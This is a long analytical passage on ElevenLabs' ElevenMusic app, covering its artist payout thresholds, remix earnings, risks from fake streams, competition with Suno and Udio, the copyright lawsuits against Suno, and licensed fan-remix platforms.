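The two services also apply their thresholds differently. Since April 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. ElevenMusic's threshold of 11,000 streams seems to apply to an artist's whole catalogue, and the artist has to reach it only once. An artist with 100 songs that each get 110 streams a year would reach it within a year, but none of those songs would earn recording royalties on Spotify. An artist whose only song gets 5,000 streams a year would earn royalties on Spotify but need more than two years to qualify on ElevenMusic.

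An artist's pay also depends heavily on whose streams ElevenLabs counts in the total. Suppose the pool is $10,000 and the service has 10 million streams in a month, of which 4 million are of songs by qualifying artists. If the total includes every stream, a qualifying artist with 11,000 streams earns $11, and $6,000 of the pool is not paid out. If it includes only qualifying artists' streams, she earns $27.50. Spotify leaves tracks below its threshold out of the calculation, so their money goes to the other tracks. Wieduwilt's phrase "total platform streams" suggests that ElevenLabs counts every stream, but he may not have meant it that precisely.

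### What 11,000 streams would have to earn

An artist who pays $9.99 a month and gets 11,000 streams a month needs about 91 cents per thousand streams to cover her subscription ($9.99 divided by 11). On the yearly plan, she needs about 73 cents. Whether she gets that much depends on the size of the pool and on everyone else's streams, as these invented figures show.

| Monthly pool | Total streams counted | Pay per 1,000 streams | Pay for 11,000 streams | After the $9.99 subscription |
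|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10 million | $0.50 | $5.50 | −$4.49 |
| $10,000 | 10 million | $1.00 | $11.00 | +$1.01 |
| $10,000 | 20 million | $0.50 | $5.50 | −$4.49 |
| $20,000 | 20 million | $1.00 | $11.00 | +$1.01 |

The artist's audience is the same size in the third row as in the second, but her pay halves because total listening on the service has doubled while the pool has stayed the same. The service's growth helps her only if it brings in more revenue as well as more plays.

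Assuming 11,000 streams every month is also optimistic for a creator who has just qualified, because the threshold is a lifetime total. If she took a year to reach it, she averaged about 917 streams a month. At that rate, she would need about 1.1 cents per stream to cover the monthly subscription, 12 times as much as in the first example.

Artists also help fund the pool they are paid from, because every artist who earns on ElevenMusic is also a subscriber. Most Spotify subscribers only listen, so their money goes to other people's music. Suppose ElevenLabs had no other income from the app and paid out two thirds of its subscription revenue, as Spotify does with its music revenue. The pool would then be $6.66 for each monthly subscriber, and artists who earned could break even on average only if at least a third of subscribers earned nothing. The service therefore needs many people who subscribe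 for the creative tools and never qualify for a payout.

There seems to be no public evidence of actual ElevenMusic payouts. ElevenLabs has not announced a total, and press coverage of the app does not report any artist's earnings. If a few artists published their earnings and stream counts, that would be enough to estimate the rate.

### Who earns from a remix

ElevenLabs says artists can earn from remixes as well as original tracks, so a remixer can apparently receive at least part of the money. It does not appear to have said whether the original track's artist also gets a share. A Product Hunt user asked about this at the launch, arguing that remixes extend the original's reach and add to the engagement that determines its creator's earnings.

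Suppose a remix gets 11,000 streams at $1 per thousand. ElevenLabs could divide the $11 in several ways.

| Possible rule | Remixer | First artist | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remixer keeps everything | $11.00 | $0 | A remix can take listeners and income from the song it is based on |
| First artist gets everything | $0 | $11.00 | Nobody can earn money by publishing a remix |
| Equal split | $5.50 | $5.50 | A small change earns as much as the song itself |
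| Four fifths and one fifth | $8.80 | $2.20 | The first artist gets little if the remix also keeps her voice |

The last rule uses Spotify's split between recordings and compositions. An ElevenMusic remix that keeps the original words and tune but replaces all of the sound resembles a cover, so the same split would be a reasonable starting point. It would be less fair when the remix keeps the original vocal, because the first artist then contributes to the recording too.

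Earnings from a remix of a remix are harder to divide. An equal split at each step would give the last remixer half, and the original artist and the first remixer a quarter each, even if nothing the first remixer added is left in the final version.

The eligibility thresholds complicate any split of a remix's earnings. A songwriter on the free plan with 3,000 streams can't earn anything. If a Pro subscriber with a large following remixes her song, he could earn from her words while she gets nothing. ElevenLabs could avoid this by holding her share until she qualifies, or by counting the remix's streams toward the 11,000 she needs. The app seems to let anyone remix an artist's songs, so she has good reason to want to know how earnings are split before she publishes.

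### Licensing a voice and winning listeners

When ElevenLabs announced the April relaunch, it said it had paid creators more than $11 million through its voice library and was "extending a similar model to music". People offer synthetic copies of their voices in the library and earn money when ElevenLabs' customers use them to narrate things like audiobooks and videos.

The $11 million is good evidence that ElevenLabs can run a payment system and does pay people. The AI Musicpreneur makes the same point, noting that the company already handles payments and tax forms. But the figure is a poor guide to what a musician can expect to earn, because it is a total for the whole library and doesn't show how many people shared it or how evenly.

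Voices and songs also bring in money differently. Someone producing a ten-hour audiobook needs one suitable voice throughout and will probably want it again for the sequel. They are buying a tool for work, and more use can bring ElevenLabs more revenue. A music listener wants variety and can skip to another song for free. If someone on the free plan plays a song 20 times, that adds 20 streams, but the listener pays nothing.

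ElevenLabs' Music Marketplace, where people buy licences to use AI-made tracks, is much closer to the voice library. In March, ElevenLabs' *Introducing the Music Marketplace in ElevenCreative* cited the same $11 million and said the marketplace extends "that same model" to music. Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11m to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* says creators earn money when a paying subscriber uses their track. ElevenLabs' *How do creators earn money on Music Marketplace?* puts the creator's starting share at 25% of the purchase price, which is supposed to rise over time for active users.

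A creator whose track sold for $10 on the marketplace would earn $2.50 before fees and taxes. At $1 per thousand streams, she would need 2,500 plays on ElevenMusic to earn as much. The same track may not do well in both places, because someone who needs 30 seconds of background music for a video, or a song for an advertisement, might choose different music from what people stream for pleasure. According to ElevenLabs, marketplace sellers give up further royalties from buyers' use of a track, so the creator would earn nothing more if a buyer used her $10 track in a hugely popular video.

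ElevenLabs also publishes a rate for its reading app, ElevenReader, whose terms give authors 60% of net revenue from titles they sell there. If a title costs $9.99 and an app store takes 30%, the author gets about $4.20, assuming no other deductions. The rate doesn't apply to titles that earn through engagement, the kind of pay ElevenMusic offers. A percentage of a sale is easier to promise because each sale brings in a known sum. ElevenLabs could still publish the percentage of ElevenMusic's revenue that goes to artists, as Spotify does for its own revenue.

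### Cheap songs and fake streams

A Pro subscriber who can make 400 songs a month can publish far more than a songwriter who spends a week on each one. In a stream-based pool, these extra songs reduce other creators' pay only if people play them, though even unplayed songs can make other songs harder to find.

Spotify's figures suggest that rarely played songs take a small share of royalties. According to Spotify, tens of millions of its tracks got between 1 and 1,000 streams in a year and earned an average of 3 cents a month each. Together they received $40 million a year, but tracks above 1,000 streams accounted for 99.5% of all streams. Excluding the less popular tracks would therefore raise an eligible artist's recording royalties from $1,000 to only about $1,005. Rarely played songs could take a larger share on ElevenMusic, where anyone can make a song in a minute and few artists are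 likely to have a large audience.

AI songs that do attract listeners are a greater threat to other artists' income, and YouTube has begun to respond. Constantin (2026) reported on December 6, in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*, that songs made entirely with AI would no longer earn money from YouTube Music and Premium subscriptions, but would keep their advertising revenue. ElevenMusic can't adopt the same rule, because every track is made at least partly with its model. It could favour songs with more human work, but it would have to judge how much of each song a person made.

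YouTube's decision also makes ElevenMusic's own payouts more important to people who make songs entirely with AI, since they can now earn less elsewhere.

Fake streams do more direct harm. Suppose the pool is $10,000 for 10 million real streams, and a fraudster uses bots to add a million plays of his own songs. He collects $909. An honest artist with 11,000 streams gets $10 instead of $11, and that $10 barely covers her subscription. ElevenLabs loses nothing at first, because the pool stays the same size and the fraudster's money comes out of the other artists' shares.

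The AI Musicpreneur defends the thresholds as a way to "filter out spam, not effort". They should deter people who upload hundreds of songs hoping to earn a few cents from each. TuneCore's *Streaming Royalty Payouts, Explained* likewise says streaming services set payout thresholds to combat fraud, not to keep artists from getting paid, although Apple Music and Tidal have no thresholds.

The thresholds are much weaker against bots. If ElevenMusic counts a stream after 30 seconds, one device playing songs around the clock could generate 2,880 streams a day and reach 11,000 in four days. The 50 followers could be 50 free accounts. A fraudster could also spread the plays across 400 songs, with fewer than 28 plays of each, so that no song stands out. Spotify's threshold makes this harder because each track has to reach 1,000 streams.

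The subscription may be the better deterrent. It costs $9.99 a month per account, so a fraudster who runs 100 artist accounts to avoid attention would have to pay $999 a month before earning anything. Using only one account would send all the suspicious plays to the same artist, which should make them easier to notice.

ElevenLabs would still have to look for fake streams, and it does not appear to have explained how it detects them on ElevenMusic or what happens to artists who buy them. Spotify withholds royalties for artificial streams and leaves them out of its charts and public counts. In serious cases it removes the track, and the distributor may fine the uploader or suspend the account. ElevenLabs could also require a minimum number of different listeners. According to TuneCore, Deezer's threshold includes 500 unique listeners as well as 1,000 streams, so one account playing the same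 songs all day could not meet it.

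## ElevenMusic compared with Suno and Udio

ElevenMusic arrived later than the song generators Suno and Udio. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued both in June 2024, more than a year before ElevenLabs released its first music model. Suno has since become the clear leader. More than 100 million people have used it, by the company's count, and more than 2 million pay for it, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*.

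A new service has to give Suno users a reason to switch, since they have songs saved there and know how to get the results they want. Suno's size also helps it improve its models. It makes two versions of every song a user requests and learns from which one the user prefers (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch*, 2026), so more users give it more data. ElevenLabs could collect the same kind of data when people compare takes in Composer, but almost certainly from far fewer people.

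ElevenMusic doesn't have to replace Suno to grow, though. Trying it costs nothing, and a keen musician might pay for both.

| | ElevenMusic | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | No user count; over 1 million songs a month (October 2026) | Over 100 million people to date, over 2 million paying (reported September 2026) | No figure known |
| Cheapest paid plan | $9.99 a month (November 2026) | $10 a month (2025) | $10 a month (2025) |
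| Sound | Music v2.5 (September 2026), no independent test known | v6 (September 2026), no independent test known | No recent test known |
| Editing | Section-by-section editor, conversational co-writer (August 2026) | Written requests to change one lyric or chorus (September 2026) | Extending a song, regenerating a section (2024) |
| Training data | "Fully licensed", according to ElevenLabs (April 2026) | Licensed music and users' preferences, according to Suno (September 2026) | Original models drew lawsuits (2024); licences followed (from October 2025) |
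| Downloads | Original songs only, 5 a day free or 400 a month on Pro (September 2026) | Monthly limit for subscribers (September 2026) | None (since October 2025) |
| Pay | Pool for qualifying artists on the app, rate undisclosed (May 2026) | Share of revenue for rights holders, rate undisclosed (September 2026) | Terms undisclosed |

ElevenMusic's price looks like a copy of Suno's. In 2025, Suno's $10 plan allowed about 500 songs a month, the same number ElevenMusic offered for $9.99 at its April launch. ElevenLabs then cut its quota to 400. Unless Suno has since raised its prices or cut its own quota, ElevenMusic subscribers get about 100 fewer songs a month for almost the same price.

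The editing tools overlap too. Suno's users can describe a change in ordinary language and supply text, audio, images or video as a starting point. ElevenMusic's Composer gives more direct control over each section's key, tempo and length. Suno's approach may be easier for someone who can say what is wrong with a chorus but doesn't know its key, although users can also make requests in conversation with ElevenMusic's Muse.

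### How large ElevenMusic is

The best available figure for ElevenMusic comes from Gizmodo, which says, without giving a source, that users make more than a million songs a month. A million songs could come from about 2,500 Pro subscribers using their full quota of 400 each, or from 200,000 people making five each, so the audience could be small or fairly large.

Suno operates on a much larger scale. It has 2 million subscribers and generates two versions per request, so a single request from each subscriber per month would produce 4 million tracks a month. Most subscribers presumably make many more requests, and free users add to the total.

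ElevenLabs has not published ElevenMusic's downloads, subscribers or revenue. Suno passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February. That is about $12.50 a month for each of its 2 million subscribers, which suggests that some pay for a more expensive plan. ElevenMusic would need about 2.5 million Pro subscribers paying monthly to match that revenue.

In April, ElevenLabs was also still building a team to sell the app and advertised a job in consumer music marketing, Music Business Worldwide reported.

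### Suno's route to licensed models

In 2024, the record companies sued Suno and Udio, accusing them of training their models on copyrighted recordings without permission. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. As part of the settlement, Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one with record companies on licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*.

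Investors kept funding Suno despite the remaining lawsuits. It raised $250 million that month at a valuation of $2.45 billion. In June 2026 it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

Suno released three new models on September 9, after signing further agreements with the music company BMG and with Believe. They are v6, the less predictable v6-wild for musicians who want to experiment, and the faster v6-mini, which free users get. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno retired its earlier models at the same time, as the Warner settlement required. Users who preferred an older model could no longer use it.

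Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from earlier models, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Axios described the data as licensed Warner music and user data, and reported that Suno was only then adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Suno may have trained the first version of v6 mainly on Warner's catalogue.

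Universal and Sony dispute that v6 is free of their music, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed songs (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). One possible way is through users' preference data. For years, users chose between songs generated by models trained on unlicensed recordings. If Suno used those choices to train v6, the new model could have benefited from the recordings without being trained on them directly. Suno says the user data consists of preferences, not uploaded audio, but this doesn't answer the objection.

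A court might still see a large difference between copying a recording and learning that people preferred one generated song to another. Those preferences are facts about listeners, and copyright doesn't normally protect facts. The labels would have a much stronger case if Suno had trained v6 on the songs its old models generated.

### The cases against Suno in December 2026

Suno still faces lawsuits despite its licences. Music Business Worldwide listed most of these cases when v6 came out, and later court filings update the two brought by Universal and Sony.

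| Who sued | Where | When | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, over 560 recordings | Boston | June 2024 | Motions that could decide the case are due by June 22, 2027 |
| Universal and Sony, over 60,202 more recordings | Boston | September 18, 2026 | Suno asked for a pause on October 30 |
| GEMA, for songwriters and publishers | Munich | January 21, 2025 | Suno lost on July 31, 2026, and can appeal |
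| Koda, for Danish songwriters and publishers | Copenhagen | November 2025 | Pending in September 2026 |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | United States | August 17, 2026 | Pending in September 2026 |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists | United States | September 1, 2026 | Proposed class action |
| SOCAN, for songwriters and publishers | Canada | September 2, 2026 | Pending in September 2026 |

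Isbell's case is about names and likenesses rather than training. Round Hill also sued Bright Data, which collects data from websites, and says damages could reach or exceed $1 billion.

In the first Boston case, Universal and Sony added a claim in August that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno admitted that it used YT-DLP, a free program for downloading online video and audio, to get training audio from YouTube, but it denies that this makes it liable. In its answer to the second suit, Suno again relies on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence, and accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

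The labels filed the second suit because the judge, F. Dennis Saylor IV, would not let them add the extra recordings to the first one, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains. The new suit greatly raises the damages Suno could owe. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, so the maximum is $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for 60,202, which is well above Suno's valuation in June. At the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, the larger number of recordings would come to about $45 million, which Suno could pay from its last funding round. Courts have wide discretion between these amounts, so the total would depend heavily on how they judged Suno's conduct.

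Suno wants the second case to wait until the judge has ruled on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) lists three issues that Suno says the first case may settle:

- whether training on the recordings was fair use
- whether the labels can rely on "market dilution", the theory that a flood of AI songs harms the market for human music even if no AI song copies a particular one
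- whether YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles the information needed to fetch a file, counts as a protection that US law forbids people to bypass.

The third issue could matter even if Suno wins on the first, because bypassing a protection can be unlawful even if copying the material behind it is lawful. The motions are now due in June 2027, so a fair-use ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. In June, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) had predicted a ruling in summer 2026. No decision on Suno's request for a pause seems to have been reported.

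The German case has moved faster. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued Suno over six well-known songs, including "Forever Young", "Mambo No. 5" and "Daddy Cool". Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA also showed that simple prompts could produce songs that largely matched the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm.

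The Munich court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs and using them for training, disclose the related revenue and pay damages. It has not set the amount, and the judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent reported on it in *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. Suno could appeal to a higher court, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, but there seems to be no report that it has.

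The court also found that Suno's training in the United States broke US copyright law. That is unusual for a German court, and GEMA presents it as a breakthrough. The finding doesn't bind Judge Saylor, who could reach the opposite conclusion about fair use.

Replacing the old models doesn't fully protect Suno from claims like GEMA's. Suno needs permissions for both the composition and the recording of each song it trains on, and it has not published a list that would show whether it has them. ElevenLabs' agreement with Kobalt addresses this by excluding songs for which only one of the two permissions is available.

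### Udio without downloads

Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and stopped letting users download their songs. After complaints, it reopened downloads for 48 hours in early November so people could save songs they had already made. It also settled with Warner that year. Licences from both companies allow it to build a different service, in which fans remix and interact with music they already know.

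Universal and Udio originally planned to launch that service in 2026. It was still in development on September 10, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). That month, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, listed Udio among the partners that had yet to launch their fan services, Axios reported. The service seems not to have launched by early December.

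People can still make and play songs on Udio, but the company has made the songs harder to take elsewhere. In July 2026, it adopted a system that encrypts its streams and lets only approved players decode them, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Such systems are meant to stop people from saving streams as files, which is essentially what the labels accuse Suno of doing with YouTube.

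Sony has not joined the settlements. According to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*, Sony filed a second lawsuit against an AI music company in New York in July, over thousands of recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the first. The article's public summary doesn't name the company, but it is almost certainly Udio, since the record companies sued Udio in New York and Suno in Boston.

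Udio is therefore the weakest of the three for someone who wants a song to use in a video or release on Spotify, however good its songs sound. That helps ElevenMusic, which lets even free users download original songs, but it also helps Suno, where disappointed Udio users would probably look first.

### Whether licensed training is still an advantage

When ElevenMusic came out in April 2026, Music Business Worldwide pointed out that ElevenLabs had entered AI music with licences, while Suno and Udio had launched without them. All three companies now have agreements with rights holders, and each has a licence from Believe.

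| Rights holder | ElevenLabs | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Agreement in September 2026, for a separate platform | Suing | Settled in October 2025 |
| Sony | No agreement known | Suing | Almost certainly suing |
| Warner | No agreement known | Settled in November 2025 | Settled in 2025 |
| Believe | Licence confirmed in April 2026 | Licence signed in September 2026 | Licence confirmed in April 2026 |

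ElevenMusic is behind Suno in access to famous catalogues. Suno can train on Warner's music, while ElevenLabs' agreement with Universal is for a service outside the app. A user who wants a model trained on hit records has more reason to choose Suno.

ElevenMusic's remaining advantage is that it has no known lawsuit over its training. Because of their services' legal trouble, Suno users have already lost access to old models and Udio users have lost downloads. A large award against Suno could bring more restrictions or higher prices. For a musician planning to build a catalogue over several years, the absence of a known lawsuit is a better reason to choose ElevenMusic than its "fully licensed" label, which Suno can now nearly match.

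The argument is limited because outsiders can't check either company's training data, and ElevenLabs' licences can expire or become more expensive. Both companies' users would also have to trust that the terms they signed up to will last.

The Boston case could change the value of the licences. If Suno wins on fair use, other developers will have a strong argument for training on recordings in the United States without paying, and ElevenLabs' licences will look more like an expense than an advantage. If Suno loses, ElevenLabs will have avoided a large bill. Either way, developers will probably still want agreements with record labels for services that use famous songs or voices directly, since permission to train doesn't cover those uses.

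### Comparing how they sound

Nobody seems to have published a blind listening test of ElevenMusic's v2.5 against Suno's v6 and Udio. v2.5 and v6 both came out in September, so even well-designed older comparisons would be of little use.

WildSongBench, a benchmark for song generators, covers 192 prompts and 17 system settings. The settings may represent fewer than 17 models, since one system can be tested in several configurations. It is unclear whether any of the models is from ElevenLabs. The benchmark's developers also built one of the systems they tested. Their results may still be sound, but they chose the prompts and the measures of success, and developers tend to value the qualities they have worked hardest on.

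Someone choosing between the three services could test them by giving each the same lyrics and description, then playing the songs to listeners in random order, at equal volume, without saying which service made each one. They would also need to decide in advance how many takes to make and which to play. Suno makes two versions by default, so playing the better one against a single ElevenMusic take would give Suno an unfair advantage.

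They would also need many judgments. With one comparison for each of 192 prompts, an even result would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A model that people preferred 55% of the time could easily appear tied or behind. Reliably detecting a preference that small would take nearly 800 independent comparisons.

Averages can also hide differences that matter to a particular musician. One model might sing English pop better, and another might follow a jazz prompt more closely. Songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that Suno had not impressed him several years ago, but that he returned as it improved and now uses it to turn rough ideas into demos. He finishes the songs with his producers, so his experience is evidence that Suno became good enough for one professional's demos, but not much evidence about whether its finished tracks are better than ElevenMusic's.

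Until better evidence appears, the most practical way to compare the three services is to run the same few prompts through their free plans. Suno's free users get v6-mini, so this would not show what Suno's paid models can do.

### What ElevenMusic still has to offer

ElevenLabs' independent catalogues set it apart slightly from Suno and Udio. Reuters reports that more than 1,800 independent artists support class actions against Suno and Udio, despite settlements with large record companies. ElevenLabs went to independents first, through Merlin. But it may not have trained the app's model on Merlin's and Kobalt's songs, and both organizations could also license their songs to Suno unless their contracts prevent it.

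The company's existing audio business is more useful. ElevenLabs can spread the cost of a music model across the app, ElevenCreative and the API, and income from speech can support the app while it is small. It is less clear that ElevenLabs can outspend Suno on music. Suno, a music company, has raised more than $650 million since November 2025. ElevenLabs raised $500 million in February 2026, but that was for its entire business, most of which is unrelated to music.

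Neither company could easily outspend Google, which can add its own Lyria music models to products that people already use. If song generation becomes a free feature elsewhere, it will be harder for all three services to charge $10 a month.

Payouts are the clearest difference between ElevenMusic and Suno. ElevenMusic promises to pay people who publish songs on the app and attract enough listeners, whereas Suno has announced revenue sharing for rights holders. Kyncl told Warner's staff that its artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers. If Suno gave rights holders 1% of its revenue, they would receive $3 million a year at February's rate, but the actual percentage is secret.

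Money paid to rights holders doesn't automatically reach musicians. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times. Artists who publish on ElevenMusic have a simpler arrangement, because their payouts don't go through a record company.

Suno may catch up with ElevenMusic on paying artists. It plans services that pay artists who agree to take part, and Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. He spoke of earning from these remixes as a future possibility, which suggests that Suno was not yet paying him for them in September. ElevenMusic already offers to pay artists when people listen to their music, but neither its rate nor its total payouts are public, so a musician can't tell whether the offer is worth more than Suno's larger audience.

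## Remixing well-known artists

When ElevenMusic launched in April 2026, a fan couldn't use it to turn a Taylor Swift song into bossa nova. Universal, Sony and Warner control most famous recordings, and ElevenLabs had no agreement with any of them. As far as is known, its deals with Merlin, Kobalt and Believe didn't cover remixes. Users could remix only music that other people had published in the app and tracks from ElevenLabs' own albums.

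### The agreement with Universal

On September 10, 2026, ElevenLabs announced an agreement with Universal, the largest record company, whose artists include Swift, Ariana Grande and Kendrick Lamar. ElevenLabs describes it as a multi-year deal and its first with a major label. The two companies will develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters. ElevenLabs will also launch a new platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of existing tracks, and have "personalized vocal experiences".

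That last phrase could mean either that a fan sings one verse of a hit in her own voice or that a synthetic copy of the star's voice sings the fan's name. The second would need much broader permission from the star.

The platform will use music only from artists and songwriters who take part. In its announcement, ElevenLabs names none of them and doesn't explain how it will pay them, though Staniszewski promises that they will be "fairly compensated". The company doesn't mention training either, so it is unclear whether artists who take part also let it train a model on their songs.

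ElevenMusic subscribers get nothing from the agreement for now, because ElevenLabs will offer the new platform separately from the app and the API. ElevenLabs says the agreement is also separate from Music v2.5, although the model came out a day later. In September, the company described ElevenMusic as an app for "generating and editing original songs" and didn't mention the remixing it had promoted in April. It may want to distinguish the two products by associating remixes with the new one.

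The headline of Angelo (2026), *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, is misleading, since the companies had launched only a partnership. The platform had no name, price, public test version or release date when ArtistDirect covered the announcement. On November 19, the Russian outlet Kommersant reported that there were still no details. No later news of the platform seems to have appeared by early December.

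### Spotify's tool and Klay

ElevenLabs will compete with Spotify for the same fans. In May 2026, Spotify announced a tool that will let paying subscribers make AI covers and remixes, starting with an agreement covering Universal's recordings and publishing. Spotify later signed Merlin, Kobalt and Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Those four companies are also ElevenLabs' best-known music partners, so its catalogue is unlikely to set it apart.

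Spotify has not launched the tool. The Financial Times' sources expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps around the Grammy Awards on February 7, and to cost $4 to $5 a month on top of a normal subscription, but said neither the date nor the price was final. On November 2, Sayers (2026) also gave 2027 as the launch year in *Spotify Plans To Charge Extra For A Controversial New Feature In 2027*.

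Klay, a startup in Los Angeles, plans a subscription service where listeners change the mix or style of existing recordings. In November 2025 it became the first AI company with licences from all three major labels and their publishing arms, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*. Klay has also built software that identifies which recordings contributed to a result, so it can pay their owners.

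Klay has been slow to release anything. When Universal first announced in October 2024 that it was working with Klay, The Verge's *Universal Music partners with AI company building an ‘ethical’ music generator* (2024) reported that a product was due within months. Nearly two years later, according to Axios, Warner's chief executive still listed Klay among the partners that had yet to launch. There seems to be no report of a launch since.

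| | ElevenLabs and Universal | Spotify | Klay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Universal, then each artist and songwriter | The label or other rights holder, then each artist | Labels and publishers; the individual artist's role is unclear |
| Who is paid | Participating artists and songwriters, terms undisclosed | The original song's artists and songwriters | Copyright owners, probably for each stream |
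| Can results leave? | Not announced | Other Spotify users can play them; no download option announced | Probably not |
| Status in early December 2026 | In development, no date | Planned for early 2027 | No launch reported |

The entry on whether music made with Klay can leave the service is based on a 2024 plan reported by The Verge. Under that plan, Klay would host the music itself and keep it from competing with artists' catalogues on ordinary streaming services. Udio's planned service with Universal would also keep users' music on its own platform. Labels have good reason to ask ElevenLabs for the same restriction, so fans may not be able to post their remixes elsewhere.

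### Do fans want to alter songs?

The case for these products has three premises: fans want to alter songs, licensed tools can satisfy them, and artists gain money and attention as a result.

The most detailed evidence of fans' interest in remixing comes from MIDiA Research, a music-business consultancy. Tatiana Cirisano, its vice president of music strategy, presented the results in June 2026 on the public-radio programme On Point, in an episode titled *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?* Among Americans aged 16 to 19, 51% agreed that fans should be able to remix and make new versions of art and entertainment they love. When MIDiA showed this group a long list of ways to modify songs, 79% were interested in at least one.

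The 79% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes anyone who liked at least one item on the list. The most popular items were changing a song's speed and mixing songs like a DJ. Neither requires generative AI, and Cirisano noted that Spotify already offers DJ-style mixing. The 51% figure is about what fans should be allowed to do, and people can support allowing remixes without wanting to make any.

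The sample may also be small. MIDiA surveys 1,000 people per country each quarter, and people aged 16 to 19 make up roughly 6% of Americans over 15. If MIDiA used a single quarterly survey, about 60 American teenagers answered, which gives a margin of error of around 13 percentage points. The figures are more reliable if it combined several surveys or recruited extra teenagers.

On the programme, Damon Krukowski, a musician who also works on AI and streaming for the union United Musicians and Allied Workers, objected to the survey. He pointed out that Spotify and Universal pay MIDiA, called the questions leading, and said his own listeners aren't teenagers. Cirisano replied that clients don't choose the questions and that MIDiA also surveys older people, though she gave no figures for them.

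People's use of music apps is better evidence than their survey answers. Mixy, an app that puts the vocals of one song over the beat of another, reached 1.5 million users and 18 million mashups within three months of its launch, according to YesPress' *Two Guys, One Phone, and 18 Million Mashups*. That averages 12 mashups per user. The profile is promotional, and a few enthusiasts could have made most of the mashups, but even a much lower figure would show that many people enjoy altering familiar songs when it is quick and free.

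People can enjoy a free mashup app without welcoming AI music in general. In a Milton Partners survey cited by Kommersant, 40% of Generation Z respondents in the United States and Britain said AI music should not be on streaming services. Cirisano expects the keenest fans to use Spotify's tool, but doesn't expect it to become a mainstream product yet. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though a minority of devoted users could still support a paid service.

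### Can licensed tools satisfy them?

A licensed tool's usefulness depends on which songs it includes. A pop song may have five writers and two producers, and Cirisano said all of them would need to opt in before fans could remix it on Spotify. If each of those seven people were 90% likely to agree and decided independently, the chance of all seven agreeing would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A song could therefore easily be missing even if its singer, label and most of its writers wanted it included.

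The songs young fans most want may be the hardest to get. Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually, and one of the Financial Times' sources said today's stars had been harder to sign up than some veteran acts. Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner in October. Its co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said in August that Spotify didn't need all the major labels or expect every artist to join. It could therefore launch before everyone has signed, but a teenager whose favourite singer is missing will have less reason to pay $5 a month.

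She could keep using unlicensed versions instead. Krukowski noted that people on TikTok constantly speed songs up and slow them down. A legal tool that costs money and keeps its results inside one app will have trouble replacing this habit unless it does something noticeably better.

Ordinary editing tools may be enough for the most popular changes. Deezer's Remix Lab, which launched in France in June 2026, lets fans change a song's tempo, add reverb or shift its genre without AI, and Deezer pays artists for every stream of the remixes, according to Constantin. It works only with selected artists, and Deezer does not appear to have published how many people use it. Remix Lab shows that a streaming service can offer remixing with artists' consent and pay them for it while the AI versions are still in development.

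### Would artists gain money and attention?

Söderström argues that a fan's remix increases the original artist's share of the streaming pool. Under the plan that Music Business Worldwide describes, remixes could go into playlists, and their plays would count toward the original track on Spotify's charts.

Suppose an artist has 1 million of a service's 100 million streams, so she gets 1% of the royalty pool. If fans' remixes add 100,000 plays and nothing else changes, her share rises to about 1.1% and she earns roughly 10% more. If those listeners would otherwise have played her original, she gains nothing. If remixes raise every artist's streams by 10%, each artist's share stays the same, so artists as a group gain only if the tool brings in new money, such as the monthly fee. A million subscribers paying $5 a month would add $60 million a year, but Spotify has not disclosed how much of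 that it would pass on.

Paying artists per stream would also work poorly if people mainly enjoy making remixes. Cirisano suspects that few listeners will want to hear other people's versions, though MIDiA hasn't asked them. Christopher Wares, who teaches music business at Berklee College of Music, doesn't see a huge market for them either. If both are right, artists should care more about their share of the subscription fee than about royalties from plays. ElevenLabs and Universal will face the same choice when they set their terms.

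The programme gave "Roses", by the rapper Saint Jhn, as an example of a remix bringing an artist attention. The song drew little notice when it came out in 2016, but in 2020 a faster remix, made without AI, reached number one in Britain and Australia. Cirisano compared success on that scale to a winning lottery ticket. A tool that produces millions of remixes will create more chances for such a hit, but each remix will compete with all the others.

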